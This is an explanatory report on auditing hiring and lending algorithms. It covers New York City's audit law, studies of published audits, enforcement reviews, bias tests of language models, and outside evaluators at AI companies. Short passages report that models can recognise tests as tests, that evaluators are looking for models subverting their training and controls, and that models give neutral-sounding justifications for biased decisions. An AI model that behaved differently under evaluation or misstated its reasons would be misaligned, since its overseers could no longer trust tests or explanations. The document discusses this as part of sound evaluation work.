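The law protects only people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion. An employer does not need an audit to use software that searches a bank of CVs for people to contact. The job must also have a link to the city, such as an office there where the employee works at least part of the time.

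### What the auditor must calculate and publish

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The groups are the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and race. For a tool that only scores people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants instead of the selection rate. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law requires no test for age or disability.

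The employer must post the date of the audit, the date it began using the tool, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

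The law sets no pass mark. One of the city's own examples is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", with these results for four of the groups:

| Group | Applicants | Above the median | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 28 | 64.2% | 1.00 |
| Black | 32 | 50.0% | 0.78 |
| Asian | 24 | 41.7% | 0.65 |
| White | 40 | 37.5% | 0.58 |

Three of these ratios are below four-fifths, but an employer that posted them could keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant could cite the figures in a claim, so an employer with bad results has a reason not to post them.

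### How the choice of data changes the result

The median is an odd cutoff for auditing a scoring tool, because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 140 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 60/140, or 0.43.

#### Data from several employers

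An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Here is how pooling can hide a gap:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Small employer | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Pooled | 500 of 1,000 | 470 of 1,000 | 0.94 |

The small employer can post the pooled ratio of 0.94 if it gave the auditor its own data. An employer that has never used the tool can rely on the pooled audit without contributing data. The employers in the pool do not have to be hiring for similar jobs.

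Pooling employers can also create a gap in selection rates that no single employer has. Suppose one employer selects 60% of both sexes from 800 male and 200 female applicants, while another selects 20% of both sexes from 200 male and 800 female applicants. Together they select 52% of men and 28% of women, a female-to-male ratio of 0.54.

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and these appeared to include results from the same underlying analyses.

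If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, and the city sets no requirements for how to produce it. About 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores give applicants in every group the same chance of being above the median, so such an audit provides no information about the tool.

#### Applicants of unknown race or sex

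In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and several audits had more people with missing data than without. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far a ratio could move if everyone with missing data belonged to one group. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 White applicants (50%) and 90 of 200 Black applicants (45%), a ratio of 0.90, and another 300 applicants did not state their race. If all 300 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 90/500, or 18%, and the ratio would fall to 0.36. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.56.

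On this assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, including those already below it. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. In the example, 100 of the 300 would then be Black, and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.60.

An auditor can narrow this range by also reporting how many of the people with missing data the tool selected. If the tool selected 240 of the 300, it rejected only 60, so it must have selected at least 40 of the 100 Black applicants among them. If the White selection rate stays at 50%, the lowest possible ratio rises to 0.87. The law requires reporting only the number of people with missing data, not their selection rate.

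The city does not allow auditors to estimate missing demographic data, so they cannot infer race from names and addresses. This avoids errors from such inferences, but an employer whose applicants mostly decline to state their race may end up relying on other employers' data or test data.

### How many employers publish audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for the information a job seeker would need to find. They did this in October and November 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

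| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With New York City jobs open | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

An employer without a posted audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be hiding a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is true, a situation the study calls "null compliance", so these figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said that, to comply, it used such tools only for jobs outside New York City. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

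Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but employers did not publish every audit, so low ratios may be more common than this count suggests. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed an audit with low ratios from its website before the search began. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, so an employer's lawyers might reasonably advise it to withhold a bad result.

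Gerchick and colleagues' results a year later were less favourable, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two findings differ less than they appear to, because the earlier one is based on individual ratios and the later one on whole audits, and a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios. The later study also included audits that vendors had posted themselves.

Low ratios can arise by chance, so the 53% does not mean that half of the tools discriminate. Suppose a tool gives applicants from each of the 14 combinations of sex and race a 50% chance of selection, and 50 people from each combination apply. By chance, the highest selection rate will typically be about 62% and the lowest about 38%, a ratio of about 0.61. An audit that reports many small groups will therefore often include a low ratio even if the tool treats every group alike. The city's rules do not require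 confidence intervals, which would let readers recognise such cases.

The published audits are also hard to track over time. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers or auditors had overwritten the old audit with the new one at the same web address. In 86% of audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires it. They recommend a public register to which every employer must submit its audits. Two of the six researchers work at the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on this subject, but they published their data and code so that others can check the counts.

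### The State Comptroller's audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work when the law passed. She also said that few people had complained (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

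In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls never reached the department. In one call, the caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply, especially since applicants seldom know which software rejected them.

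The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The department made little use of its own procedures for investigating such cases or of the help available from the city's technology office.

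The gap between one and 17 shows how much the result depends on the reviewer, even when the task is to compare a public document with a list of requirements. But the 17 are only potential violations, and some companies may account for several. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the comparison could not identify employers that had failed to publish a required audit.

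The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor the yearly deadline, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. However, it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all of the potential violations the Comptroller had found. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

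Enforcement may become stricter anyway. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new data analysis division, and that algorithmic decisions were among Levine's early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, published in October, reports that his AI strategy includes enforcing existing laws. It is unclear whether this has led to any penalties under Local Law 144.

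### An audit of source code

An impact ratio describes a tool's results but not how the tool works. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes an audit that examined a tool's inner workings. The tool's maker, pymetrics, assessed applicants with short online games. A client's successful employees played the games first, and pymetrics trained a model to find applicants who played like them. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on earlier players whose sex and race the company knew. The company promised to release only models that satisfied the four-fifths rule on this test.

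Researchers from Northeastern University examined the source code and data to see whether the company kept that promise. They asked five questions:

1. Does the code apply the four-fifths test correctly?
2. Do the models use sex or race as an input?
3. Could someone get round the test?
4. Do the company's procedures protect against mistakes by its staff?
5. Are the assumptions behind the test sound?

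The auditors concluded that pymetrics applied the test as it had described, and that sex and race were not inputs to the models. Local Law 144 does not require an audit to establish either fact. A good ratio in a published audit could result from chance, whereas a working check in the code applies to every model the company releases.

The audit did not establish that the games measure anything a job requires. Under *Griggs*, the legality of a test that excludes one group more often depends on whether it does. The constraint also applied to earlier players, so a client with a different mix of applicants could still see a ratio below 0.8.

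Pymetrics paid the university for the audit, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper. Critics objected that a company has too much influence if it pays for an audit, helps define its scope and shares authorship of the results. The researchers replied that their agreement let them publish unfavourable findings. Payment alone is a weak objection, because somebody has to pay auditors, and employers or vendors usually pay for Local Law 144 audits too. The narrow scope is a bigger problem. The researchers tested the company's own promise, and a company can choose a promise it expects to keep. Outsiders also can't repeat the work, because the code is private.

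### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over information that it would not publish voluntarily. An important current example is a case against Workday, whose hiring software is used by more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that the software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). The case tests whether a vendor can be liable for its customers' hiring. This question does not arise under Local Law 144, which places its duties on employers and employment agencies.

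In May 2025, the federal court in northern California provisionally allowed applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* reported that claims under California law could also go ahead. The judge had called Workday's argument that the state's civil rights laws did not apply to it "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

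The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants with claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to refuse to let them and to break up the age group. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings in which Workday gives its account of the evidence from discovery, where each side must share evidence with the other. The case concerns three features. One compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the job's requirements, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them using different training data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Among the employers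 in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had switched on at least one of the features and nearly 500 had not.

A Local Law 144 audit would reveal little of this. It covers neither age nor disability, and it does not have to include how an employer configured the tool. The feature that finds past applicants may not need an audit, because the law excludes searches for people who have not applied for the job. Discovery can also uncover individual people's scores and what recruiters did with them.

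But discovery can't produce data that nobody collected. Workday says the data contain no applicants' ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. It also argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people.

Workday's comparison between employers is less convincing. Workday points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had switched on a feature. But people join such a case because they were not hired, so their reports would look alike even if the software had rejected thousands of older applicants.

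A better test would compare the interview rates of older and younger applicants at the same employer before and after it switched on a feature. Suppose the employer interviewed 20% of applicants over 40 and 25% of younger ones before the change, and 12% and 24% afterwards. The ratio would have fallen from 0.80 to 0.50, which would be evidence against the feature if nothing else had changed. The plaintiffs would need applicants' ages, though they might be able to estimate them from graduation dates on CVs.

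### Illinois and California

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, even unintentionally, against protected groups in hiring and other employment decisions. Employers may not use ZIP codes as a proxy for these groups and must give notice that they use AI. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, report that as of 16 June 2026 the state had postponed its detailed rules on these notices. Unlike New York City, Illinois prohibits the discriminatory result itself but does not require a yearly audit that would reveal it.

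California's regulations on automated hiring systems took effect on 1 October 2025. They allow a court deciding a discrimination claim to consider whether the employer tested its tool for bias, and how well. A vendor that screens applicants for an employer can count as the employer's agent. Employers must keep the data from these systems for four years, so a future plaintiff in California should be able to find out whether a tool scored them.

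## What carries over to general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks that its maker did not specify. The best-known kind is the large language model, which produces text in response to a written instruction called a prompt. A recruiter can paste in a CV and ask whether to interview the applicant, and a lender can paste in a loan application and ask whether to approve it. Discrimination law applies to these decisions as it does to a tree ensemble's, but many methods for checking tree ensembles don't work on language models.

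### Audits that change only a name

The usual test gives a model two applications that are identical except for a detail that suggests the applicant's race or sex. Researchers have long used this method, called a correspondence experiment, on human employers. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) proposed using it to audit language models in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They found moderate race and gender disparities, which changed little when they varied the application materials or the task description.

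Later audits disagree about the size and direction of the gaps. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tests 14 models, each on 24,024 paired job postings. That is enough pairs to detect small gaps, since the margin of error is only about 0.3 percentage points if a model's answers differ in 5% of pairs. The direction of the bias reversed between older and newer models. Only one model favoured names associated with White applicants, and it also favoured men's names. An employer relying on an audit of an older model could therefore be wrong about which applicants its current model disadvantages.

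Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found almost no demographic effect. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the applicant's name, and planned 36 comparisons in advance. With 36 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84%, so they corrected for the number of comparisons, and none of the gaps was significant afterwards. They planted gaps of known size in the data, and the test measured these roughly correctly, so it could have detected a large real one.

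The advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect that Vohra and Ravikiran measured, so an employer that asks a model to compare two candidates should ask twice, with the order reversed the second time. When two applications were identical except for the candidate's race or a hobby, the models always rated them equal. This is weak evidence of fairness, because real candidates never have identical CVs.

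A test that changes only the applicant's name can also miss bias involving other names in the file. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, added transfers that differed only in the sender's name to applicants' bank statements. Seven models classed 15.7% of transfers from English names as foreign, and the rate for non-English names was 58 percentage points higher on average. An agent designed for the task narrowed the gap to 33 points. If a lender asks for more documents when money seems to come from abroad, applicants who receive money from relatives with non-English names will have to supply them more often.

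### Gaps that return in realistic settings

Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate removed most of its bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still worked under more realistic conditions. They took about 110 real CVs from IT workers, changed the names and asked commercial and open models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

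In the simple version of the test, the gaps were minimal. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, even though the warnings were still in the prompt. The gaps always favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. US employment law protects all four groups, so an employer could be liable for gaps in this direction too.

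The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the 12 points may not apply to current ones. But the experiment shows that a model can pass a simple test and fail when an employer adds ordinary details to the prompt. It also shows that bias can occur without names. When Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network, the models' decisions still differed between historically Black colleges and mainly White ones.

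In some of the tests, the models were asked to reason briefly before answering, and they gave neutral-sounding justifications for decisions that the paired test showed to be biased. A lender therefore can't meet its duty to give reasons for a refusal by asking the model why it refused, because the reply may not mention what changed the decision. The lender has to change facts in the application and see which changes alter the result.

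#### Editing the model's internal calculations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. In simplified form, their method does the following at each layer:

1. It averages the activations for prompts about Black applicants and for prompts about White ones. The difference between the averages, rescaled to length 1, is a direction u.
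2. It measures how far each average lies along u and takes the midpoint, b.
3. When the model reads a new CV, the method replaces each list of activations v with v − (v·u − b)u, whose position along u is always b.

For example, if the two averages are 2 and 6, the method moves every CV to the midpoint, 4. The method handles gender the same way. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by less than 0.5% for two of the open models and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models.

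This is the nearest equivalent to switching on a monotonicity constraint, but it guarantees much less. It removes only the information along one direction per trait, and the evidence that this is enough comes from tests. It also requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a model from another company usually doesn't have.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a test of mortgage underwriting that used 1,500 pairs of invented applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income and loan details but names associated with different races. As the title suggests, a model can make fair decisions even when its internal calculations are biased. A tree ensemble that never tests race provably doesn't use it, but a language model that reads a name may represent race internally without any effect on its decisions in the test. With a different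 prompt, that representation could affect them. Finding one is therefore a reason to test more prompts, but doesn't show that the model breaks a rule.

### Writing a rule for a prompt

A tree model has named inputs, and the values of each numeric input are ordered, so anyone can identify two applicants who differ only in income and tell which one earns more. A prompt is text, and there is no agreed scale for ranking one prompt above another.

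The problem is manageable when the firm uses a fixed form. Suppose a lender's prompt is a template T with one blank for income, v, and others for the remaining facts, z. The rule that a higher income must not hurt the applicant is then

P(approve given T(v, z)) ≤ P(approve given T(v′, z)) whenever v < v′.

The formula uses probabilities because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same application can get different answers. A result covers only this template, so the lender has to test the rule again if it rewords the instructions.

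Free text is harder to test. Suppose an applicant's letter says, "I earn more since I took a second job at night." Changing the income in this sentence may also change what it implies about the applicant's health, family or job security. No other version of the letter differs only in income, so the tester has to choose which version to compare with the original.

Rules against using a trait have the same difficulty. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine models on 620 versions of CVs, keeping the listed languages the same in every version. Models could still recover applicants' sociocultural background from the remaining prose, with an overall success rate of 0.757. An employer can delete a name, but removing every clue from the prose would mean rewriting the description of the applicant's career. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) deals with decisions that change with the wording when the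 facts stay the same. Whether that breaks a rule depends on whether a way of writing counts as a stand-in for a protected group, as engine size might for sex.

Faster computers won't remove this limit, because people first have to agree on the missing comparison, for example by listing the edits that count as changing only race. Broader rules, such as "do not mislead the user", are even harder to verify, because nobody has a definition that a program could apply to every possible answer.

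### What formal methods can establish

Once someone has written a precise rule, proving that a model obeys it is difficult because present methods are limited. A language model with a maximum prompt length has a finite number of possible prompts, and if its maker turns off the random choice of words, it always gives the same response to the same prompt. In principle, checking every prompt would show whether the model obeys the rule. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces has 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 pieces each, compared with about 10^34 regions for the 20-input scoring model considered earlier.

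Solvers can handle many tree ensembles because each tree depends on only a few tests. In a language model, almost every word can affect all later calculations. Proof methods for neural networks usually bound the output of each layer, and those bounds tend to get looser from layer to layer.

There seems to be no published proof that a commercial language model with billions of parameters obeys a non-use or direction rule for every prompt. Published proofs about the type of network used in language models mostly concern small networks and narrow questions, such as whether swapping a few words for synonyms can change a label. FairProof covered only tiny networks, and FairZK did not check every possible input.

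A firm can sometimes get the guarantee from the code around the model. In the mortgage example, a lender could replace every sender's name with the word "SENDER" before the bank statement reaches the model. Two statements that differ only in those names then produce the same prompt, so the names cannot affect the answer. A validator can confirm this by checking the short program that replaces the names. As with the ban on using sex in insurance pricing, other details may still hint at the information removed.

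The lender can also make a score monotone in income without knowing anything about the model. It fills in the template once for each income band up to the applicant's own, asks for a score each time and uses the highest:

| Income in the template | Model's score | Score the lender uses |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 61 | 61 |
| 30,000 | 66 | 66 |
| 40,000 | 64 | 66 |
| 50,000 | 70 | 70 |

A higher earner's score is the maximum of a list that includes all the lower earner's scores, so it can never be lower. This works only if the model always gives the same score for the same prompt and if income appears nowhere else in the application. It also requires several queries per applicant, and that number multiplies if the lender wants the same guarantee for other inputs.

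### Measuring a model with no fixed population

A lender can estimate approval rates because it knows who applies. A general-purpose model has no single population of uses, since one customer might use it to write code and another to screen nursing applicants. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 1,000 coding tasks but in only 1 of every 100,000 ordinary questions. A test with equal numbers of each would find serious mistakes in about 5 of every 10,000 cases. A customer that only writes code would see about twice that rate, and one that only asks questions would see almost none. The right mix depends on how each customer uses the model, so it can't be found by testing the model.

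Even with an agreed mix, ruling out rare failures takes many tests. As with replayed decisions, 3,000 random tasks without a failure only put an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the true failure rate. If customers run a million such tasks a day, that still allows up to about 1,000 failures daily. Lowering the limit to 1 in a million takes about three million tasks without a failure, which is practical for short questions but not for work that takes an agent several hours. Language models can also recognise some tests as tests, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, so good results don't guarantee the same behaviour in normal use.

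An individual employer can avoid the problem of an undefined population by testing its own prompt on its own applicants, and Karvonen and Marks's results are a good reason to do so. With general-purpose AI, an audit that pools data from several employers, as New York City allows, is even less informative than usual, because each employer's prompt in effect creates a different tool.

### Keeping track of what is running

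To save a fixed copy of a system built on a language model, a firm needs the model version, the prompt, any documents the model can look up, the tools it can use and the settings that control randomness in its output. Staff can change many of these in seconds. A firm that rents its model can't fingerprint the model file, so it has to trust the supplier's version name.

Random choice also weakens the replay test. If a model approves an application 90% of the time, two runs disagree in 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) even when nothing has changed. The validator can turn off the randomness or compare approval rates over many runs.

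These are limits of current practice. A supplier could keep old versions available, commit to a fingerprint of the model and warn customers before changing it. The reversal in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* suggests that an employer should repeat its bias tests whenever the model version changes, even if the CVs and instructions stay the same.

### Outside reviewers in AI companies

Some AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine their models and safety practices. These reviewers mostly look for large-scale dangers such as misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. They don't usually test for differences in how a model treats job applicants. But as with an examination of a lender, the value of their work depends on what they can see, what they can publish and what counts as a failure.

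On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Five days later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR had done under older and narrower terms. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

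| Arrangement | What reviewers see | Who controls publication | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank examination | Whatever examiners request | The regulator, which keeps most findings confidential | The law, since the 2026 model guidance is not binding |
| New York City hiring audit | Data from employers or the vendor | The employer, which must post a summary | None |
| METR's October review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic had a veto but did not use it | None, only a judgement of whether the risk was low |
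| METR staff inside Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | METR, except for redactions in set categories | Thresholds that Anthropic writes itself |
| OpenAI's assessors | What each agreement covers | The assessors, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays | No common one |

#### What access changes

The section of the risk report that METR reviewed in October argues from a series of claims, such as that severe misalignment unnoticed by Anthropic is "very unlikely". Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". However, they had only Anthropic's own account to work from, and the allegations against Earnest show why that is a weak basis.

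OpenAI's assessors work on site but address narrower questions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert their own or their successors' training and controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

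#### What outsiders can check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much the right to publish matters. Anthropic let METR see extensive internal data on how far AI was speeding up its research. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Under the terms announced in October, Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

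A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. White refused to give the committee the full version but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". According to the letter, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and estimated that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

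Financial regulators also withhold evidence, as New York's did in its Apple Card report. But Anthropic decided what the public would see of its own examination, whereas the regulator made that decision in the Apple Card case.

#### Who sets the pass mark

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic writes these thresholds itself, and its August report includes an updated one for automated AI research. Similarly, Upstart's monitor could not impose its own test for whether a fairer model performed well enough.

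Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. This would give evaluators something definite to test, as the four-fifths promise did in the audit of pymetrics. It would also share that audit's weakness, because a company can choose claims it expects to pass testing. A regulator could reduce this problem by deciding which claims a developer has to make.

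#### Whether reviewers can act on what they find

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank examiners, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

The argument about access is hard to answer, since a bank cannot dismiss its examiner. The argument about independence is less conclusive, because METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which a captured reviewer would be less likely to do. Still, nobody can tell what a reviewer without those ties would have concluded. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to fund their work.

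An Illinois law signed in July 2026, SB 315, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to have independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

Illinois could run into the same problems New York City had with its hiring audits. Few employers there posted an audit, at least one audit used random scores, and the city's enforcers missed most of the potential violations that state auditors found. Illinois could avoid much of this by specifying what evidence auditors must see, keeping a public register of audits and having officials repeat a sample of the auditors' checks. A yearly audit may also miss models that a developer trains, uses and replaces between audits.

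### Models that act, and models with one narrow job

The record of scoring models may be a poor guide to AI agents. A scoring model only returns a number, while an agent can run programs, send messages and decide what to do next. Small risks add up over a long task. If each of 200 steps has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one is 18%, even though the agent would look very reliable in a test of single answers.

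The timing of the risk also differs. A lender's tree ensemble can't affect applicants before the lender uses it, so a validator can wait for the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for advanced AI, because a company may use a model internally long before release. It says that a recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so testing final versions could not have caught it. Examiners of such companies therefore need to see training and internal use, a need with no real equivalent in lending.

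The comparison works much better when a firm gives a general-purpose model one narrow job. Suppose a lender uses a language model only to read payslips and copy the yearly income into a table, which a monotone tree ensemble then uses for scoring. The proof about the ensemble still holds for the incomes in the table. The language model's errors are easy to measure, because staff can read a random sample of payslips and compare the figures. If they check 2,000 payslips and find 20 wrong incomes, the estimated error rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.5%.

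The lender should calculate this rate separately for different groups of applicants. The mortgage agents that mistook transfers from people with non-English names for foreign money were doing a similar reading task, and an average error rate would have hidden much of the difference between groups. US bank regulators have left generative AI out of their model guidance, but a bank can still run these checks.

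When the use is narrow, a firm can also compare a language model with a conventional one. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares several language models with a purpose-built hiring model on accuracy and bias. If a tree ensemble performs about as well as a language model, a firm that has to prove its compliance has good reason to choose the tree ensemble.
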